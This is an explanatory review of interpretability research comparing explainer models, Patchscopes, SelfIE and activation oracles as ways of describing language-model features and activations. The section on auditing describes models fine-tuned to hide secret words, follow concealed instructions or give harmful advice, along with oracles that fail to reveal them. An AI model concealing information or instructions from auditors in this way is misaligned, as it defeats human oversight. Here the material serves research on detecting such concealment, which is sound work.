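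On 100 neurons, the tuned GPT-4o-mini's descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those written by one of the researchers, the best of four annotators. The researcher had access to the simulator and could revise descriptions to raise their scores. But the model had 25 attempts per neuron to the researcher's three, and the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions. With an untuned Llama 70B as the simulator, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34, so the model's lead narrowed from 0.06 to 0.04.

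Selecting and training on one score can raise that score without making the descriptions more accurate. Puri and colleagues found that many of Transluce's descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity, meaning that the neurons were also strongly active on other things. The tenth of descriptions with the highest simulation scores did only marginally better than the rest on clarity, and worse on purity. Puri and colleagues used a prompted explainer, and its descriptions had slightly lower clarity but much higher purity than Transluce's. Transluce's tuned 8B explainer had learned to write descriptions that got high simulation scores, but these did not always describe the neurons well.

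### What the top examples hide

Transluce, like OpenAI before it, gave the explainer only the texts on which a neuron is most active. A neuron or feature may respond to something else at lower activation levels, and no explainer can describe responses to texts it wasn't given. Choi and colleagues saw neurons influence the target model's behaviour at activation levels that the neurons' descriptions did not cover.

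Paulo and colleagues measured the effect by giving Llama 70B either the top examples or examples from the whole range. With the wider range, the median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 to 0.77 and the median detection score from 0.72 to 0.74. For one feature, the top examples led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Weaker examples showed that the feature also responds to "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and including these in the description raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

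Examples from a wider range of activations can also make the pattern harder to find. The explainer described another feature as responding to food and leftovers when it was given the top examples, and this explanation had a detection score of 0.89. When given random examples, it wrote a vague explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. A stronger explainer might have identified food from the random examples. Weak activations are often only loosely related to the strong ones, so capability could matter even for a simple feature.

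Researchers now usually combine a feature's top examples with examples from across its activation range. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer receives up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range. Two medium-sized models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, write descriptions and test each other's. The tests include passages that activate a similar feature but not the one described, because random passages are too easy to reject. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) addresses a related problem, that some features respond to several concepts, by giving each such feature several descriptions.

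### Harder tests bring back the advantage of strong explainers

Gains from a larger explainer shrink quickly when a rough description is enough. They last longer in tests that require an exact one. Puri and colleagues had six models describe features of Gemma 2 2B and measured clarity:

| Explainer | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.66 |
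| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The 1-billion-parameter model, the only explainer clearly smaller than the target, did much worse than the rest. It often failed to answer in the required format, so its low score reflects trouble following instructions more than trouble understanding features. Among the larger explainers, clarity rose slowly with size and was still rising at GPT-4o. Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, a gain slightly larger than the gap between Llama 70B and GPT-4o.

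More recent models show a larger effect. *SAEExplainer* compared descriptions by GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Neuronpedia, the public database of features. It measured the percentage of texts written from a description that activate the feature, at two layers of each target model.

| Target | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 and 28 | 54 and 47 | 56 and 50 |
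| Gemma 2 9B | 21 and 28 | 39 and 49 | 40 and 49 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38 and 16 | 35 and 19 | 44 and 19 |

For the two smaller targets, the stronger explainers did between 1.6 and 1.9 times as well as GPT-4o-mini, which counts against the claim that any competent model is good enough. Yet GPT-5 and Claude were close to each other, and for Gemma 2 27B neither improved much on GPT-4o-mini. This could be because a larger target has harder features, or because the autoencoder for Gemma 2 27B was wider, with 131,000 features against 16,000 and 32,000 for the other two. Features of wider autoencoders are harder to describe exactly. Within Gemma 2 2B, Puri and colleagues saw clarity fall from 0.57 to 0.46 when the number of features rose from 16,000 to 65,000.

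Even a very strong explainer can miss a simple pattern. GPT-5 described one feature of Llama 3.1 8B as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s". The feature did not activate on a sentence full of such verbs, but it activated strongly on a list of film titles containing the word "Hates". GPT-5 surely could have recognised that pattern, and testing a few ordinary verbs would have ruled out its answer.

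Han and colleagues let their explainer test its guesses this way. Testing helped at every layer of every target, but the results did not follow target size. At one layer, accuracy at generating activating texts rose to 0.67 for the 20-billion-parameter model but reached only 0.28 for a 4-billion-parameter one. This is weak evidence about size, because there were so few features per layer and the two models had different kinds of units, but a small target clearly doesn't guarantee features that are easy to explain.

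### Features that split, stay silent or don't exist

The view also depends on autoencoders finding parts that are simple. When researchers train a wider autoencoder on the same model, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. A general mathematics feature may stop activating on algebra once a separate algebra feature exists, because training rewards the autoencoder for using fewer features at once. The description "mathematics" then fits every example of the general feature but is wrong about algebra. No explainer, however capable, can detect this error if it receives only texts on which the feature is active.

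Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) measured how common such gaps are. They gave 15 texts that activate a feature to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. The test didn't use a description of the feature, so a bad description couldn't explain a low count. In an autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

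People who didn't know where the texts came from judged 79% of the failed ones indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. Most of the failures therefore came from the features, not from poor writing. Only 6% of the well-scoring features were this unreliable, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when the text was shortened. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. The average also got worse as autoencoders got wider. Wider autoencoders are the usual way to get smaller parts, so making the parts smaller can make them less dependable.

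An autoencoder can also miss a concept altogether, leaving the explainer no feature to describe. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* cites work in which autoencoders that reconstructed activations well found only a small fraction of the true features, and other work in which two autoencoders trained on the same data learned different ones. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations based on observed behaviour are superficial and that collecting the examples is expensive, so they have the explainer read the feature's direction instead.

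### When a simple part needs a capable reader

A part can have a short description that is hard to find. Suppose a feature is active on mathematical proofs that contain a mistake. An explainer that can't find the mistakes will write "mathematical proofs", since all the examples are proofs. "Proofs with a mistake" is just as short, but the explainer has to be able to check proofs to come up with it. Paulo and colleagues accept a version of this point. They write that describing a feature by its inputs requires the explainer to approximate the computation that leads up to it, which may be difficult when the target is highly capable and the task is hard.

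They suggest describing some features by their effects instead of by what activates them. For example, one feature of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but what activates it has no simple description. They amplified a feature and gave the explainer a list of the next tokens that became more likely. If these tokens are "4", "10" and "40", the description is "numbers". They then checked whether a second model could recognise the described effect in text that the target generated with the feature amplified.

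Features with poor descriptions of their inputs did slightly better than others on this test. The explainer was Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller than the target, and its only task was to identify what a short list of words had in common.

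## The view that a model can read its own activations

A language model has to use its own activations to answer a question. In the Dallas example, the later layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku used a representation of Texas to produce "Austin". If those layers can use it to name a capital, they may also be able to use it to write "this is about Texas". On this view, a model doesn't need a stronger model to explain it. The explainer can be a copy of the target, so a larger target comes with an equally large explainer.

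This argument has a gap, because a model may use information that it can't put into words, much as people follow grammar rules they can't state. Also, in ordinary use a model never receives one of its middle-layer activations in place of a word, so its training hasn't prepared it to describe one. Most research on self-explanation tests whether a model can describe its own activations at all, without testing whether another model would do it better.

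### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gave the method a general form with two runs. In the first run, the target model *M* reads a source prompt *S*, and the researchers save the activation *h* at token position *i* and layer *ℓ*. In the second, an explainer *M*\* reads a different prompt *T*, which asks for some piece of information. When this run reaches layer *ℓ*\*, the researchers overwrite the activation *h̄* at position *i*\*:

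*h̄*(*i*\*, *ℓ*\*) ← *f*(*h*(*i*, *ℓ*))

The explainer then continues from that layer and generates text as usual. The map *f* converts the target's vectors into vectors for the explainer. In the simplest case *M* and *M*\* are the same model, and *f* leaves the vector unchanged. (In *Patchscopes*, "target" refers to the receiving model and prompt, the opposite of its meaning here.)

For example, the researchers gave "Diana, Princess of Wales" to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Meta's first Llama, and saved the activation on the last token. Their second prompt listed three names with descriptions, such as Leonardo DiCaprio as an American actor, and ended with an "x" that had no description. They replaced the activation of "x" with the saved one at the same layer, and Vicuna then wrote a description for it.

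| Layer | Vicuna 13B's description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | A title of queens and queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles, with her dates |

In the first layers, the vector represents little more than "Wales". By layer 6, attention has added information from the earlier words. The second prompt doesn't mention Diana, so the information that identifies her must have come from the vector. The vector need not contain her dates, because Vicuna could have recalled them once it had identified her. Ghandeharioun and colleagues accept that the explainer can add information that the vector doesn't contain.

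They repeated this with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular names in a set of trivia questions, and compared the resulting descriptions with Wikipedia's short descriptions. The similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and was much lower for the obscure names. The fall may come from the method, because when the researchers insert the vector at layer 7, the earlier layers have already processed the letter "x", and the model can still use that when it processes the words that follow. Vicuna described Paris Hilton as a socialite and television personality at layers 5 and 6, but at layer 7 it wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept". A failed description therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing from the activation.

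The usual way to test for such information is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from activations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared probes with Patchscopes on 12 kinds of facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To find a country's largest city, they inserted the country's activation into the prompt "The largest city in x". The Patchscope was clearly more accurate on six tasks and about equal on five. On currencies, the Patchscope scored 51% and the probe 18%. But the comparison favoured the Patchscope, because its answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of insertion layer, while the probe got one guess and was often trained on fewer than 40 examples.

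A model can also fail to use information in its activations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected 46 two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic, for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. It answered 20% of the full questions correctly when asked directly and 36% when told to think step by step. When the researchers moved the activation for the first step's answer to where the second step needed it, the model answered 50% correctly, again counting the best choice of layers.

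### Patching into a larger model

The explainer can be a different model if *f* converts the vectors. Ghandeharioun and colleagues moved activations from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, using a learned linear map with an offset. Vicuna 13B generally described these activations better than Vicuna 7B did, for both popular and obscure names. This fits the view that explainers should be stronger than their targets, although the larger model may only be identifying the person from the vector and adding more facts from its own training.

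The results were different for Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. The 6.9-billion-parameter model described its own activations better than the 12-billion-parameter model described its own, and moving activations from the smaller model to the larger one helped less. In a simpler test, the explainer had to name the token that the target would predict next. With the best choice of layers, it was right up to 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. A larger model can thus read some of what a smaller model from the same family represents. These experiments don't show whether a smaller model could explain a larger one, because the explainer was always the larger model.

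### SelfIE

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) independently developed nearly the same method, mostly using Llama 2 70B Chat. They prompt the model to summarise a message, but put five placeholder tokens where the message should be. At layer 3, they replace the activations of all five tokens with the activation they want explained.

The model often continues past what the activation contains. It may turn a vector for Mount Everest into "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". To separate the two parts, Chen and colleagues give each word *t*ᵢ of the explanation a relevancy score:

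*P*(*t*ᵢ | prompt, earlier words, *h*) − *P*(*t*ᵢ | prompt, earlier words)

A word's score is how much the inserted activation *h* raises its probability. "Everest" should score high, while "attraction" should score low because it is likely after "popular tourist" with or without the activation.

One test of accuracy used passages from a generator of text adventure games, which describe what happens to objects. The model received the activation from an object's last mention and had to choose between two states of the object, such as open or locked for a door. It was right about 60 to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and did better with activations from later layers. This accuracy matches that of a probe trained on 100 examples.

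The smaller Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were less accurate at explaining themselves than the 70B model. Much of the gap came from failures to follow instructions. The 7B model chose neither option in 27% of its answers and the 13B model in 18%, compared with 4% for the 70B model. Among answers that did choose an option, all three models had similar accuracy, so in this test the small models read their own activations about as well as the large one did.

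Chen and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify activations that affect behaviour. They told the model to value humans above aliens, and it did so in all of 100 invented dilemmas. They then used the descriptions to choose two activations, and trained layer 6 to produce one, related to equality, in place of the other. Afterwards the model gave humans and aliens equal weight in 96% of the dilemmas. After the same kind of edit with randomly chosen activations, it did so in 1%. The descriptions evidently helped them find activations that affect the answer, at least in this case.

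### The length of the inserted vector

An SAE feature is a direction, so researchers who insert one into a model must also choose a length. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, found that the explanation depends heavily on this choice. To have Gemma 2B, a small Google model, explain one of its own features, they replaced a word's vector with the feature's and asked the model what the word meant. The model gave contradictory explanations when the inserted vector was too short and generic ones, such as that the word refers to "something specific", when it was too long. The best length differed between features, and the model wrote fluently at every length, so a reader couldn't tell from the style which explanation to trust.

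Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore generated 32 explanations per feature at different lengths and ranked them automatically. One signal was whether the model's state at the end of the prompt resembled the feature. Another was how uncertain the model was about the first word of its answer, since this uncertainty often dipped near the best length.

They compared the explanations with Neuronpedia's labels, which GPT-3.5 had written from a few top examples. They manually checked 100 features on which the two methods had seemed to disagree. By a lenient standard, only the self-explanation was right for 33 features and only the label for 9. By a stricter standard, the figures were 20 and 21. A self-explanation often gave a word's general meaning when the feature responded to the word itself. For a feature active on "compile", for instance, the label named the word and the self-explanation conveyed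 the wider idea.

On these features, a 2-billion-parameter model explained itself about as well as a much more capable model explained it from examples. However, the labels came from a simplified procedure, and a sample of disagreements doesn't show how accurate either method is overall.

One feature of Gemma 2B is active on words that begin with "Char". When the model was asked what the feature means, it suggested a gift, presumably because of "charity". The model represents the spelling, but a question about meaning doesn't get the model to report it. Kharlapenko and colleagues had some success with a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word four times.

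### Training an explainer on known contexts

Training can prepare a model for this unfamiliar kind of input, but it requires activations whose correct descriptions are known. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which gets such activations by controlling what the target reads. They give the target an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and save its activations during the conversation. Another language model reads the instruction and writes questions about it, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", along with the answers. The researchers then fine-tune a copy of the target to give those answers from the activations, without the instruction. Barez and colleagues note that the learned skill may not carry over to other kinds of activations.

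The answers in this training are correct about the target's input. Whether they are also correct about what the target computed depends on how much of that input it represents and uses.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on a wider mixture of about a million examples:

| Training task | Examples |
|---|---|
| Predict the text just before or after the tokens that the activations came from | 600,000 |
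| Answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is positive | 336,000 |
| Answer questions about the target's instructions, using LatentQA's data | 64,000 |

Any text can supply examples for the first task, since the text itself contains the answer. Each prompt to the oracle gives the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the vector *h* at each placeholder to

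*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *v* is the target's activation. The formula keeps the direction of *v* and gives it the same length as *h*, so nobody has to search for a good length. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector because, when they replaced *h* instead, the activations at the placeholders grew up to 100,000-fold during training.

They made oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. Each oracle explained the model it had started from, or a further fine-tuned version of that model. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen and 90 for Llama.

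### Finding what a model conceals

In an auditing test, researchers fine-tune a model to have a secret or bad habit, and an auditor tries to discover it. In one, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. They saved a version's activations while it refused to reveal the word, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right about 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, so it couldn't have found the word in the text or learned it in training. This is good evidence that oracles can read information from activations, even though this one usually missed the word.

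In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed a secret instruction encoded in its prompt. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. Ordinary prompting did even better because it could get the model to reveal the instruction in its output. Oracles matched or beat prompting on the secret words and on a test about the user's gender.

The last test used models fine-tuned to give bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on the same harmless prompt, and an agent based on GPT-5 used the oracle's answers to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the topic. It scored about the same when it used a specialised method that needs tuning for each task instead of the oracle.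 Most of these models misbehaved only on their topic, so there was little else for the agent to find.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised the concern that explainers may only reconstruct the target's prompt. It introduced a test in which the target learns facts about invented people through fine-tuning, then reads a prompt that contains only a name. In their own version of this test, Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles for the three open models named a fact such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. The Claude oracle reached 35%. When asked directly, the open target models answered such questions correctly over 80% of the time, so their oracles missed most of what they had learned.

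But on yes-or-no questions, the targets got only about 55% right, and the Llama and Qwen oracles did better than their targets. Fine-tuning may have taught the targets to repeat facts in one form without making those facts easy to use in another.

### More varied training, same size

Karvonen and colleagues also trained oracles on parts of the mixture. The full mixture gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, they trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. The one whose data included text prediction did better on most tests than the one trained only on the other two tasks, and an oracle trained on all million examples did better still. All three oracles had 8 billion parameters, so the gains came entirely from training, which suggests that an oracle that fails may need better data rather than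 more parameters.

The oracles were often wrong, and because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, they usually gave an answer anyway. In a summary for Anthropic, the researchers also warn that an oracle might infer from scattered clues that a user is Irish when the target had represented the clues but not the conclusion.

### A small adapter on an unchanged model

Fine-tuning turns the explainer into a slightly different model from its target. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the model unchanged and trained only the map *f*. Their simplest adapter is

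*f*(*h*) = *αh* + *b*

where *α* is a single number and *b* is a vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, that makes 4,097 numbers to learn. They trained some adapters on SAE features that already had labels. For others they used topics from Wikipedia: they saved the activation for "Tell me about [topic]", subtracted the average over all topics, and paired the result with descriptions of the topic.

One SAE feature left out of the adapter's training was labeled "The assistant should complete a code snippet", but only 2% of the texts that Llama wrote from this label activated the feature. Without an adapter, Llama described the feature as a small hill, an alarm or a formal meeting, depending on the length of the inserted vector. With the adapter, it described code for event listeners and callback functions, which run when something happens in a program. At all three lengths, at least 98% of the texts written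 from this description activated the feature. Pepper and colleagues picked this example because it was striking.

About 85% of the improvement in training loss came from *b*, which is the same for every activation. On its own, *b* makes the model write generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. The information that distinguishes a feature for code from a feature for hills still has to come from *h*. This suggests that untrained self-explanation fails largely because the model doesn't identify what kind of answer to give, and less because it can't use the activation.

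The table shows what percentage of the texts written from a description activated the feature. The "paraphrased" row uses the best of six wordings for each label, which makes the comparison between labels fairer.

| Source of the description | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation, no adapter | 36 | 48 |
| Original labels | 51 | 50 |
| Original labels, paraphrased | 56 | 60 |
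| Self-explanation, simplest adapter | 59 | 67 |

A slightly larger adapter reached 70% for the 70B model. The adapters did better than the labels they were trained on. Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy points, where the line can be more accurate than any one point. When the test was recognising texts that activate a feature rather than writing them, the 8B model's best adapter only matched the labels, but the 70B model's adapters still did better.

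Pepper and colleagues also trained small oracles on the same data, fine-tuning the model as Karvonen and colleagues had. The oracles identified 82% of topics and scored 62% on the SAE features, while an adapter identified 83% of topics and scored 59% on the features. Changing the model's weights therefore added little on these tasks.

### Reading an unstated step

Topic vectors and SAE features each represent roughly one thing, whereas an ordinary activation represents many. To test adapters on ordinary activations, Pepper and colleagues used statements such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which Llama 3.1 8B completes with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. They had the model describe its own activations at every layer and token, ten times each, and searched the descriptions for the unmentioned name. The name appeared at least once for 91% of 500 statements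 with the adapter and for 56% without the adapter.

Each statement involved about 6,400 descriptions, so finding the name once is an easy test to pass. Where both methods found it, it appeared in 4.3% of the descriptions with the adapter and 0.4% without. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have had to pick it out from thousands of descriptions. Probes for the same names succeeded on 86% of statements, so a much simpler method could recover most of this information. The explainer could also have inferred "Plato" from a representation of the book, even if the target hadn't.

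### Self-explanation as models grow

The 70B model has higher scores in the table, but the two Llama models had different autoencoders, and each model wrote its own test texts, a task the larger one probably does better. The higher scores therefore might not mean that larger models explain themselves better.

Pepper and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on four Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each model described its own activations for the same Wikipedia topics, and a separate text-matching model checked which of about 50,000 topics each description fitted best. Self-explanation, averaged over the middle half of the layers, improved with each increase in model size and showed no sign of levelling off. Without adapters, all four models almost always failed.

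Larger models generally write better descriptions, so the researchers also asked each model to describe the topics from an ordinary prompt, without naming them. Performance on this task stopped improving at an intermediate model size, while self-explanation kept improving. Better writing and wider knowledge therefore don't account for the whole gain.

The adapters might account for some of it, because they replaced *α* with a full matrix with *d*² entries for a model of width *d*, so wider models also got larger adapters. The 14B and 32B models have the same width, and using each model's best single layer, the 32B model identified 32% of topics and the 14B model 40%. Pepper and colleagues suggest the equal adapter size as one possible reason, along with differences in which layers represent topics most clearly.

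Models of similar size also differed widely. With the same type of adapter and six attempts per topic, Llama 3.1 8B identified 94% of topics, Gemma 2 9B 81% and Qwen 2.5 7B 53%. How a model was built and trained can matter a great deal for self-explanation.

All four Qwen models had to describe the same encyclopedia topics, most of which were probably familiar even to the smallest model. The results are evidence that familiar content doesn't become harder for models to read in their own activations as they grow. They don't show whether a 72-billion-parameter model can describe content that it represents but a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't.

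## The view that these explanations say little about the internals

Suppose a target model processes the words "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". An explainer model receives the target's activations, is asked for the official currency, and answers "the New Zealand dollar". It may have read the dollar from the activations. But it may have found only "New Zealand" there and supplied the currency from what it learned in training. The answer is the same either way, so a test that counts correct answers can't show how the explainer got it.

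Sceptics think much of the reported success is guessing. People already have the target's input text, so an explanation is useful only if it adds something about the target that they couldn't get from that text. On this view, many scores instead measure how much the explainer knows.

### The same questions without the activations

The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B as explainers of their own activations, using six kinds of facts that earlier papers had used to test explainers. As a control, the researchers gave the same model the target's input text and the question as an ordinary prompt. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens. The table shows Llama's accuracy in percent. The "trained explainer" was fine-tuned on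 LatentQA's questions and answers.

| Fact | Patchscopes | Trained explainer | Text only | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 31 | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Food's country of origin | 21 | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete's position | 41 | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 73 | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Product's maker | 32 | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 28 | 41 | 43 | 42 |

The trained explainer and the text-only control both averaged 64%. For Ministral, the control averaged 68% and the trained explainer 61%. The trained Llama explainer did better than the control on the two questions about athletes, but overall the activations gave no advantage over the text. Patchscopes did much worse, and its results were unstable. Its average rose from 38% to 49% when the researchers ran the same test in a different order.

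The last column tests one way an explainer could succeed without learning anything new about the target. The researchers trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. With the activations of every token, the reconstructions were nearly word for word. With a single activation, they kept the structure but lost the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". An explainer can therefore do well by recovering the text and answering from it, which later papers call text inversion.

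The explainer must get at least the subject of the text from the activations, because it never received the text itself. But these six sets of facts can't show that it also gets any information the target added to what was in the text.

### Targets that have learned something different

An explainer can guess correctly when it and the target have learned the same facts. To separate what the two models had learned, the researchers invented 72 people with six attributes each, such as a country and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target on 500 short texts about each person. The target was then given only "My name is" and a name, and the explainer answered questions about that person. There were three versions of the facts. The last column shows how often the trained explainer named the right country.

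| Version | Example | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan | 72 |
| Attributes shuffled between people | Mohammad Aziz, France | 3 |
| Invented names and attributes | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria | 0 |

In the last version, neither the trained explainer nor Patchscopes gave a single correct answer for Llama on any attribute. The target correctly completed sentences about these people 50 to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute.

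The researchers also graded the explainer's answers about the target with shuffled facts against the original facts. On countries, the explainer now scored 94%. The target had learned, for example, that Mohammad Aziz came from France, but the explainer nearly always named the country that suited the person's name.

The zeros may have occurred because the activations didn't contain the facts. A model that reads only a name may not compute the person's favourite food at that point. In a follow-up with 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe was right only 18 to 38% of the time, so these facts were at best hard to find. But missing facts would not justify the 94%, because the explainer should not have named a country if the activations didn't contain it.

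### How a larger explainer can score higher without reading better

The researchers then reversed the set-up, so that the explainer had learned about the invented people and the target, an ordinary Llama, had not. An explainer that described only the target's knowledge would have scored zero. The trained explainer scored between 12 and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24 and 50%, because the explainer's own knowledge had ended up in its description of the target.

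This matters for comparisons of size, because larger models generally know more. As a rough model, suppose an explainer reads the answer from the activations in a share *r* of cases, and guesses correctly in a share *g* of the rest. Its score is

*s* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*

Two explainers that each read 20% of the answers from activations can get different scores if one guesses better. If the smaller one correctly guesses 30% of the other answers and the larger one correctly guesses half, they score 44% and 60%, which could be mistaken for a difference in how well they read activations. If an explainer scores *s* and a control without activations scores *g*, the share actually read is (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), which is 20% for both. Real guesses won't be this independent of reading, but the example shows why each explainer needs its own control.

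A larger target can make the problem harder to detect. Two large models trained on similar text have learned many of the same things, so the explainer's predictions about the target will often be right even if they are guesses. They will be wrong mostly where the target has learned something unusual, which is where people most need an explanation. This is an inference from small models, since the experiments used only 8-billion-parameter models and did not test the effect of scale.

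### Knowledge without reading

The same researchers tried having Ministral explain Llama's activations. Ministral could name 85% of the currencies correctly when given the text, but none from Llama's activations, compared with 79% for the explainer made from Llama. On the other five kinds of facts, Ministral scored between 5 and 20%. For a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave Japan as the country of origin.

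This is a problem for the idea that one model can explain another, but it also limits the sceptics' case. If knowledge alone produced the high scores, Ministral should have scored highly too. An explainer also has to read enough from the activations to guess about the right subject. The researchers suggest that their training may have been inadequate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It used a more elaborate adapter, and its Qwen models could read activations from Llama and Mistral models.

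Zhao and colleagues also split reading and answering between two models. The first writes out the text it finds in an activation, without seeing the question. The second answers from this text alone. If the text mentions only "an award ceremony" and the answer gives a date, the date must be a guess. The first model can still invent details, though the researchers found that it made up patients' names far less often than explainers trained to answer questions directly. Because the first model learns to reconstruct the target's input, this design can expose guessing but can't show that the target has added anything to the input.

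### Oracles that leave out what is there

An explainer can also fail to mention something that the target does represent. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. They then trained oracles on the same set of tasks, varying only which model supplied the activations. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model's activations was especially bad at finding "leaf".

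| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the secret word (%) | Named it or something close (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94 | 99 |
| A copy with a different secret | 71 | 86 |
| A copy with the same secret | 35 | 51 |

These figures are for targets trained only on the hinting game. When the targets had learned to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and their scores were closer together.

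The oracle trained on the original model could read the word from the activations, so the word was present there. Bersia and Gaintseva confirmed this with a logit lens, which uses the model's own output layer to convert an activation into scores for words. They applied it to the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. The secret word ranked high while the target was giving hints, but was much harder to find in some other settings. Linear probes identified the secret almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence because the probes were trained and tested on activations from the same fine-tuned copies. They may have learned to recognise the copy rather than the word.

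The information also reached the oracle. A probe on one of the oracle's late layers identified the word far more often than chance, even though the oracle's output layer often ranked it low. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than removing it from other layers. Evidently, the oracle encoded the word but its fine-tuning suppressed it in the output.

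Which word an oracle missed depended on the oracle's training, not on the target. In a target with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. Perhaps a word present in every training example never helps an oracle choose between answers, so the oracle learns to disregard it. The experiments didn't test this explanation and covered only one base model and five words.

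Every target and oracle in this study had 8 billion parameters and came from the same base model, yet the success rate ranged from 35% to 94%. A low score on a large target therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the explainer is too small. The target may also represent a concept that the oracle doesn't mention.

### Vague and unreliable answers

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the public Qwen3 oracles on tasks unlike their training tasks, mostly with the 32-billion-parameter model. A language model judged 49% of the oracle's answers about the target's reasoning to be vague or generic. Other answers were specific but wrong. For example, the oracle described the letters of "BANANA" while the target was working out how to arrange plates in a circle. On arithmetic problems, it kept predicting 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138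 or −8,369.

In one test, they controlled for the text by writing pairs of problems, one complete and one lacking a necessary number, and collecting neutral phrases that the target wrote in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received only the activations for these phrases. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information. This suggests that the oracle was responding to the words, although the target may not have detected the omission, in which case there was nothing for the oracle to find.

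Another test used topics that Qwen3 normally censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. Its training had apparently weakened the censorship inherited from Qwen, so it could answer from its own knowledge. An auditor who ran it only with activations might have thought that it was reading the censored information from them.

The wording of a question can also override the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, the trained explainer agreed with a question about the New Zealand coin that asserted the currency must be the shekel. It correctly answered "the New Zealand dollar" when a differently worded question tentatively suggested the forint.

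### Tests where the text lacks the answer

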